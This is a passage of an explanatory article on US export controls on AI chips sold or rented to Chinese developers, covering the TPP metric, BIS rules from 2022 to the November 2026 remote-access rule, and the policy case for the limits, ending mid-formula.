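# US limits on chips used to train Chinese AI models, and China's response

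## AI chips, model training and the US limits on sales to China

The United States restricts the sale to China of the processors that companies use to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models. In August 2022, the US government informed the American chip designer Nvidia by letter that its most powerful processors needed a license for China. That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, published the first general rule. The Biden and Trump administrations have since tightened, loosened and again tightened the limits. A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends them to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Its stated aim is to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in training advanced models on US chips. China's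 government objects to the controls and has responded with measures of its own. The two sides, and many American experts among themselves, disagree about how much restricted computing power still reaches Chinese developers, whether Chinese-made chips can replace it, and how much the limits slow China's best models.

### What an AI chip does

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To produce a word of text, a computer converts the input into numbers and multiplies them by one table of weights after another. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations do not depend on each other's results. An AI chip, or accelerator, therefore has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, while an ordinary processor has at most a few hundred more versatile ones. Nvidia's H100, on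 sale since 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (numbers eight binary digits long). A chip processes shorter numbers faster but with less precision.

An AI chip's arithmetic speed is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, must deliver the model's weights fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, and an interconnect must carry results between chips. US rules have at various times limited arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed, and Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips around whichever feature the current rule measured.

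Training means adjusting a model's weights until the model performs well. The computer gives the model a passage of text and compares its prediction of the next word with the real one. It then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks, and the weights stay fixed.

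Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), because the prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token and the correction takes about four. According to Meta, Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A single H100, working on 16-bit numbers at 40% of its top speed (a typical rate for large runs), would need some 3,000 years to do this. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, which at the same rate would need a little over two months. Frontier models, those among the most capable in the world at a given time, have since used considerably more compute.

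These chips must work together because a model is too large for any one of them. At 16 bits each, Llama's weights alone fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. The corrections and running records needed for training take up several times as much again. Developers therefore split the model across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every step, and one slow link can hold up the whole group. A country cannot easily make up for weak chips by buying more of them, because each additional chip adds computing power but also increases the amount of data the chips must exchange.

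In inference, a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training took, and a few chips can often produce it. When a model writes text one token at a time, the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. A chip can therefore be poor for training and good for inference. But developers now put a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model generates many attempts at a task and the training process reinforces the successful ones. Generating the attempts is inference, so chips that suit inference contribute to training too.

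Few companies can supply such hardware. Nvidia dominates the market, and AMD is its main American rival among sellers of general-purpose AI chips. Both design their chips and have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures them. SMIC uses older equipment than TSMC because export controls bar it from buying the most advanced machines.

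### How a US export control works

Export controls work through licensing. BIS keeps a list of goods and the destinations for which each one needs a license. A company that wants to ship a listed chip to one of those destinations applies to BIS, which decides with other departments, including Defense and State. Exporting without a required license is a crime.

A license is easier or harder to get depending on the review policy BIS applies to the good and its destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows an unusual reason to approve, and companies generally treat the policy as a ban. Under case-by-case review, BIS judges each application without a presumption either way. Much of the change since 2025 has been to move particular chips from one policy to the other, though they still require a license.

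BIS can act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of its authority, allows it to issue final rules without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. It can also notify a single company by letter that a named product now needs a license. Nvidia has received such letters more than once, and each time the public learned of the new limit from the company.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law covering only exports from the United States would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on American design software or machines, so the rule covers chips from TSMC regardless of who designed them.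 The version for AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in its November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm also describes a related measure for factories, which presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. The manufacturer or packager must overcome that presumption before it can ship the chip freely.

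The rules sort countries into groups. China, including Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Since 2023 they have also taken into account where a company is based. A firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China needs a license for its data center in Malaysia, just as it does for one in Shanghai.

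Separately from these groups, BIS maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organizations it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a license to send these organizations goods that others in the same country could buy freely. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Also in 2020, it extended the foreign direct product rule specifically for Huawei, which ended TSMC's open business with the company. Alibaba or Tencent can therefore lawfully buy a chip that Huawei cannot.

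### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a measure it calls total processing performance (TPP). The official formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can reach in theory. The factor of two is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. With speed given in ordinary operations, as on a manufacturer's data sheet, the formula shortens to trillions of operations per second times bit length.

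The H100's score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The chip does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by 16 gives the same score. BIS multiplies by bit length so that a designer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia's data sheets also list a speed for the H100 that is twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. BIS ignores this figure and counts only "dense" operations, which do not skip zeros.

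TPP is a theoretical maximum for one chip. It leaves out memory and interconnect, so BIS has had to add separate limits for each.

### The rules on direct sales since 2022

The US government imposed the first limits in August 2022, in a letter telling Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the A100, then the standard chip for training, and the newer H100. BIS followed with a published rule on October 7, 2022, which applied only to chips that met two thresholds: a score of 4,800 on the measure that later became TPP, and an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, with a score of 4,992 and an interconnect of exactly 600, still needed a license, as did the H100, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Chips below either threshold remained legal to sell. Nvidia promptly made two for China, the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the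 originals but had interconnects of 400 gigabytes a second. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as an H100, and they bought many.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised that rule and dropped the interconnect test, which blocked sales of the A800 and H800 to China. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license regardless of its interconnect. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, to prevent anyone from assembling a powerful processor out of small, dense chips that each stayed under the limit. Chips with a density of 5.92 or more needed a license if their TPP was at least 1,600. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least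 3.2. Exporters could send these to China after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer. King (2023) reported in *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China* that Nvidia had told investors its sales to China and other affected destinations would "decline significantly".

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just within these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have brought it into the lower tier. It can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as an H100. But its memory is larger and faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350, and the 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth. The H20 was weak for training but strong for inference, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China without a license.

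BIS next restricted HBM itself, in December 2024 rules that, according to Squire Patton Boggs, aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Nvidia could still ship the H20 with its memory already attached, but Huawei could no longer freely buy the same memory for its own chips. H20 shipments stopped after BIS informed Nvidia by letter in April 2025 that the chip needed a license, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect or the two combined.

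The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses for the H20. Fortune (2025) linked the reversal to a truce in the US-China trade war. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. That share was based on his announcement and dealings with the companies, not on a published export rule. Nvidia sold few H20s to China after the reversal, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them.

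For months Trump hinted that he might allow sales of a reduced version of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 and H200. On November 4, 2025, the White House ruled out selling the most advanced Blackwell chip to China "at this time", The Wire China reported. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory, so it is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 in arithmetic and suits training as well as inference.

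BIS set the terms in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application moves from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, comes in just under both limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a special model for the Chinese market does not qualify. The exporter also has to meet a number of conditions:

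- Exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counting from the chip's launch. The preamble states the cap in units and the regulation itself in aggregate TPP, which comes to the same thing for a single model.
- The sales may not delay any US order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
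- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment there, before export, and confirm the specifications.
- No military or military-intelligence user may receive the chips or use them over a network, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and six other countries.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

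BIS will consider an application that meets all of these conditions, but can still refuse it. The new policy also covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Covington (2026) notes that shipments from other countries, and transfers of the chips within China, still face a presumption of denial, which rules out routine resale. Sales to the foreign sites of Chinese companies face the same presumption. Somewhat oddly, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its own data center in Singapore.

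The government collects the 25% fee through a tariff introduced alongside the rule, not through the rule itself. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Chips from TSMC have to enter the United States for the laboratory test, and they incur the tariff on arrival. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for export licenses, but neither prohibition covers a charge on imports.

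Licensing was slow, and by May 11, 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested in 21 applications. These figures come from a House committee report, which the Associated Press summarized in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. The Pentagon lists all three as having ties to the Chinese military, but its list is separate from the export regulations' definition of a military user. Being on the list does not by itself block a license, so the approvals did not necessarily breach the January conditions.

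US approval does not guarantee sales. The first H200s arrived under Chinese import licenses in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) put the total in mainland China at only about 40,000. On its November 17 earnings call, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for its third quarter. It also announced that it had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation there, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The company was then under heavy scrutiny over a customer in Singapore that US officials suspect of smuggling its chips into China.

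### What companies may sell to China in December 2026

The November 2026 rule mainly concerns data centers outside China. The day after it took effect, a BIS spokesperson said that H200 licensing is based on the January rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restriction, Broadband Breakfast reported. The status of the best-known chips is as follows, with TPP calculated from the manufacturers' specifications.

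| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Direct sale to a user in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | License needed under the 2025 letter |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

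Companies may sell weaker data-center chips without a license if the chips stay under both the 2023 thresholds and the bandwidth limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security has set by letter. These chips are of little use for training a frontier model. High-bandwidth memory needs its own license unless it is already part of a finished processor. Buyers on the Entity List cannot rely on the January terms for any chip.

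A Chinese cloud company can still legally obtain limited numbers of chips of the class that trained the leading models of 2024, but the US government must approve each sale. The main supplier has withdrawn from this market, although its existing approvals would allow it to ship.

The ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is executive policy, so a president can change it as quickly as Trump changed the policy on the H200. Congress is moving to write the ban into law. The House's final version of the annual defense bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On December 9, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described the package as on track to pass within days.

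## US limits on training models for Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese developer can train a model on AI chips it rents from a data center in another country, sending its data and code over the internet and downloading the finished weights. Until November 2026, US export rules did not restrict most of this remote access, even when the developer could not legally have bought the same chips.

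### Why renting chips abroad was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, because the chip stays in the data center and the customer gets only the results of its calculations. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley. Similarly, BIS considered that a company that let foreign customers run a program on its American server had not exported the program, provided they could not download it.

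Sending the chips to the data center was an export, but it often needed no license. BIS did not require one for exports to Malaysia, Singapore or Japan, and the rule on Chinese parent companies depended on who acquired the chips, not on who used them over a network. A Malaysian operator could therefore import H100s and rent them all to a Chinese developer. BIS had not used its power over chip exports to restrict such rentals, though Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that it could have.

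Chinese companies used this freedom extensively. Tan writes that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train models for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider, which Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* identifies as Datasection. Nvidia could not have sold these chips to either company. Chinese customers have five-to-seven-year reservations for much of the computing power now under construction in Southeast Asia.

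The Biden administration took a first step toward limiting chip rentals in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and included some limits on cloud access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### The policy statement of May 2025

On the day of that announcement, May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) published a two-page policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which it presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It described three situations in which a company or person might need a license:

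- A company supplies AI chips to a data center operator, knowing that the operator will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another country in Group D:5.
- An operator that already has the chips turns them over to training for such a company. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, although no chip moves.
- A "US person" supports such training through a service, a contract or employment. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, US companies, and anyone who is in the United States.

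For all three, the license requirement applies only if the party has "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence use or user. A cloud company that trains a shopping assistant for Alibaba does not meet this condition, regardless of how many chips it uses.

"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, which BIS can infer if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. In the statement, BIS reminded exporters that they may not "self-blind" to escape a license requirement, and referred them to its lists of warning signs. The law firm Miller & Chevalier concluded in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that the statement put cloud providers on notice about Chinese customers, which might let BIS impute knowledge to the providers in some cases.

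BIS also threatened that, even without a violation, it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese parties if the models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses. A listed company would have trouble buying more American chips, so even a lawful contract carried some risk.

The statement covered only training, not running a finished model. BIS defined training as feeding large amounts of data into a model while optimization algorithms improve its performance. It set no minimum amount of computing power, so in principle a small training run for a Chinese military-intelligence body could require a license while a huge commercial one did not. Tencent made its Japanese deal seven months later, which suggests the statement did little to deter ordinary commercial renting.

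### Huawei's chips and Chinese companies' overseas units

On the same day, BIS issued guidance on Chinese-made AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance concerned data centers both inside and outside China, since an operator might otherwise avoid US rules by installing Chinese chips.

BIS based its reasoning on the foreign direct product rule. CM Trade Law explains that if a Chinese company designed or produced chips this powerful, they are probably subject to US jurisdiction wherever they are, because their makers very likely used American technology, software or machinery. A US license may be required both when the designer sends its production technology to the factory and when the factory sends finished chips onward. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that the guidance covered both transfers. If someone skipped a required license, anyone who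 later buys or uses the chip knowing this can also be breaking the law. BIS made an exception for companies that obtain a chip solely to analyze or test what it can do.

BIS first announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. While China protested, BIS soon softened this to a warning about the risks, but its legal theory did not change. A data center operator in Malaysia that replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's may still be violating US law, although BIS would have to establish how Huawei had the chips made.

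On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that suppliers need a license to sell advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line and AMD's MI350X, to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, including foreign subsidiaries. The 2023 rules already required this. But Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips abroad without licenses, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. The uncertainty probably came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten parts of the earlier regulations. Morrison Foerster observes that after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies could not be sure which of those parts still applied.

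The May 2026 confirmation covered buying chips and did not affect renting them. That August, the US government began to map how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, prompted this effort by drawing attention to renting.

### The November 2026 rule

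The resulting rule appeared days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. BIS, the office that normally writes export controls, said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy (BIS 2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, calls this Treasury Secretary Bessent's "Commerce coup". According to the note, Bessent and others had pressed the Commerce Department for months to put Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the smuggling investigation, on the Entity List. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on November 23.

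BIS issued the 132-page rule without prior notice or public comment, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule's main provision concerns data centers that serve companies from countries under US arms embargoes but are located elsewhere. Johnson instead describes the rule as a limit on data centers in the embargoed countries.

In that provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, BIS attached a condition to the chips rather than declaring computing power to be an export. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a license if they know that a data center will use it to give a company from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to a "significant" volume of computing power. BIS reviews applications case by case.

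This review policy makes it easier to license chips that a Chinese company will rent than chips it will own. A supplier faces a presumption of denial if a Chinese company wants to install H200s in its own data center in Tokyo, but not if a Japanese operator wants to install the same chips and rent them to that company.

Access becomes significant when the chips involved total more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of theoretical chip performance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses for direct sales. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked data centers". These are sites whose operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster between two connected buildings. BIS refers in one passage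 to access for "an entity" and in another to "companies", so an operator with several small Chinese customers would be prudent to add up their access.

**Parent companies.** As in the rules on direct sales, a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore is a Chinese customer. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a middleman who rents chips from an operator and rents them on to a Chinese developer. BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This can be difficult because, as Tan notes, shell companies can hide ownership and virtual private networks can disguise where a user is.

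**Later changes of use.** Using a lawfully installed chip for a new customer can require a license. For example, a German operator that buys H100s for European clients and then rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold needs a license for the change, even though the chips have not moved. Whoever makes the change needs the license, including an owner who bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Under the usual *de minimis* provisions, a foreign product is exempt from US jurisdiction if its share of controlled American content is small enough, but BIS has excluded these provisions here.

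BIS presents the rule as a way to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models, but the license requirement depends on the amount of computing power, regardless of its use. BIS also refers to a level of power suitable for "training or running" advanced models. A provider that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company needs a license even if the company uses them only to answer chatbot users. This makes the rule broader than the May 2025 statement, which applies only to training with a known weapons or military-intelligence connection. The rule is narrower in one respect, because the earlier statement has no minimum amount of computing power and still applies below the new threshold.

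Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media service shows each user, are exempt from the license requirement at any size because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems. It is hard to enforce because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, although they have the technical means to do so.

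**Data centers inside the United States.** The new control does not cover American data centers, although its explanation mentions data centers "wherever located". The license requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and none of these takes place when Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company for use in Virginia. According to Tan, this is true even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) confirms that the rule does not restrict Chinese companies from renting chips in American data centers, and reports an estimate that these rentals make up about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. The third situation in the May 2025 statement can still apply to these rentals, because it concerns support by US persons regardless of where the chips are, but it requires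 knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

A separate part of the rule concerns smuggling chips more than renting them. BIS now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because it sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. For countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, it also restored the license requirements that applied before the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has warned that it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

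Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need these five-country licenses if the supplier reports the transactions. Microsoft can therefore continue to equip its data centers in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. The exclusion covers only the country requirement. If Microsoft rented more than 12,000,000 TPP in Malaysia to a Chinese company, the control on remote access would still apply.

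The table shows how these provisions work together in some invented cases. It assumes that nobody involved knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

| Arrangement | License under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| A Japanese operator rents 700 H100s to a Chinese developer for training | Not needed |
| The operator rents 5,000 H100s to the developer for training | Needed |
| The operator rents 5,000 H100s to the developer to run a chatbot | Needed |
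| The operator rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | Not needed |
| A cloud company in Virginia rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | Not needed |
| A Malaysian operator imports 700 H100s for Malaysian customers | Needed |
| A US cloud company sends 5,000 H100s to its Malaysian data center for non-Chinese customers | Not needed, but the supplier must report |

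The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made in foreign factories. When the designer or its parent is in a country to which chip exports require a license, manufacturers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that such a processor is a controlled data-center chip.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, so an operator can rent up to 757 of them to a Chinese company without a license before exceeding the limit of 12,000,000. The Blackwell processors in Nvidia's GB200 systems run a little faster than the separately sold B200 and have a TPP of about 40,000 each, which allows about 300 of them. Nvidia installs them in racks of 72, so four racks, with 288 processors, stay under the limit, but a fifth would exceed it.

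DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, gives an idea of what a cluster of this size can do. Its developer reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed. On 758 chips the calculation is

2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours ≈ 153 days.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips in about eight weeks. A Chinese company could repeat the run in five months on a rented cluster of about the size at which the license requirement begins. This estimate assumes that the smaller cluster works as efficiently as DeepSeek's did. It also leaves out the experiments before the final run, which DeepSeek's figure also excludes. DeepSeek-V3 took unusually little computing power to train for a model of its ability.

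For most large models, the limit is much tighter. Training Llama 3.1 405B would take one H100 about 3,000 years, so 758 H100s would need about four years, and the model would be long out of date by the time they finished.

The threshold is even further below the frontier of 2026. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, estimates that matching Colossus 2, the data center of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, would have taken 280,000 H200s in March 2026, about 370 times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the threshold. Even the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold, and Tan judged them sufficient to fine-tune a frontier model (to train an existing one further for particular tasks) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

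Below the threshold, a Chinese company can still fine-tune smaller models, test new training methods and run finished models for a moderate number of users. It could also rent 750 H100s from each of twenty unconnected data centers in different countries, for a total of 15,000, without any center passing the limit. The slow long-distance links between the sites would make these chips poorly suited to a single large training run. If the sites did work together as one system, they would arguably become linked data centers, and the operators would need licenses.

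But reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because each can generate attempts at a task without constantly exchanging data with the others. Inference is also easier to spread out. Tan also warns that developers can split a training workload over several clusters to conceal its total size. Each operator sees only its own part and may not know about the rest, in which case the license requirement does not apply to it. The threshold is therefore a strong barrier to renting one large cluster, but a weaker barrier to combining computing power from many small contracts.

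### Deadlines and the dispute over past rentals

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, but BIS allowed some time for existing business. Suppliers have until December 21 to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the chip research firm of that name. Data centers that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue doing so. The public can comment until January 19, and BIS can revise the rule afterwards. SemiAnalysis also reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

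BIS says an operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS can cut off the operator's supply of new chips, which is a serious threat to a growing cloud company but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it needs for a long contract. Such an operator may argue that it has made no new export or transfer and is only continuing to serve the same customer on the same machines.

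Lawyers also dispute how BIS describes the law as it stood before November. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments for Chinese companies "significant but contestable", and advises operators to review their enforcement risk. Some companies signed contracts believing that renting was legal. If any of their arrangements already required a license, they could face penalties for past conduct even if they apply for one now.

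Wiley's account of the older law supports the operators. Wiley writes that before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the chips could not be sent. It considers the rule a substantial narrowing of BIS's old position but not, on its face, a complete reversal. Jensen Huang, who stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November, made a similar point to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, when he called remote access "a feature of the last policy", Rogelberg reports. Huang had an interest in this reading because Nvidia sold the chips.

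BIS's long record of advisory opinions makes it hard to argue that renting out chips commercially was in itself illegal. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and an extension would have been unnecessary if the old rules had already covered renting. BIS has a better case where a provider knew it had a military-intelligence customer, because the May 2025 statement dealt with that situation directly. It could also act where a Chinese company secretly owned the chips it claimed to rent, since buying them would have required a license under the older rules.

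### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS controls remote access only through the export and transfer of chips, so it has little power over data centers in the United States. Congress has considered giving it direct authority over remote access. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Introl. The bill has not become law, and the Senate has its own narrower bill, S. 3519.

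The House bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill* quotes John Moolenaar, a cosponsor and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, as saying that it "makes it clear that cloud compute is subject to U.S. export control law". The bill would not ban any rental by itself. BIS would first have to write regulations. It could then require cloud companies to check their customers, and penalize those that did not, both in the United States and abroad. Tan argued in May 2026 that restrictions should cover American and foreign data centers at the same time, because limits on foreign ones alone would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America. The November rule created that incentive by limiting only foreign data centers.

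Supporters of the law disagree about which kinds of cloud service it should cover. With infrastructure as a service, a customer rents computing power and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider also supplies ready-made tools, such as those for training a model. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program over the internet, such as a chatbot. The Senate text covers only infrastructure. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends that the Senate include platforms too, since a Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform.

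The House text appears to cover software too, so BIS could control foreign access to American AI models as well as chips. According to the IAPS brief, the government has already tried this without a specific law. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the rules about military-intelligence users, and it was unclear whether these rules allow BIS to control the use of a model over the internet when its weights stay in the United States. IAPS suggests that Congress use the bill to define what BIS may do in such cases.

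## The case for limiting the computing power Chinese developers can train on

Supporters of the limits disagree about which chips to ban and what the bans should achieve, but most of them start from the same argument:

1. How capable a model becomes depends heavily on how much computing power its developer can spend on training.
2. The most capable models are useful for warfare, espionage and hacking.
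3. Outsiders cannot reliably separate civilian from military AI in China, so refusing to sell to military buyers alone would not work.
4. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips.
5. By withholding those chips, they can keep Chinese models behind American ones by a margin that matters.

### From computing power to a military lead

The link between training compute and capability is the best-documented part of this argument. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted text. The prediction error L closely followed a formula:

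L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

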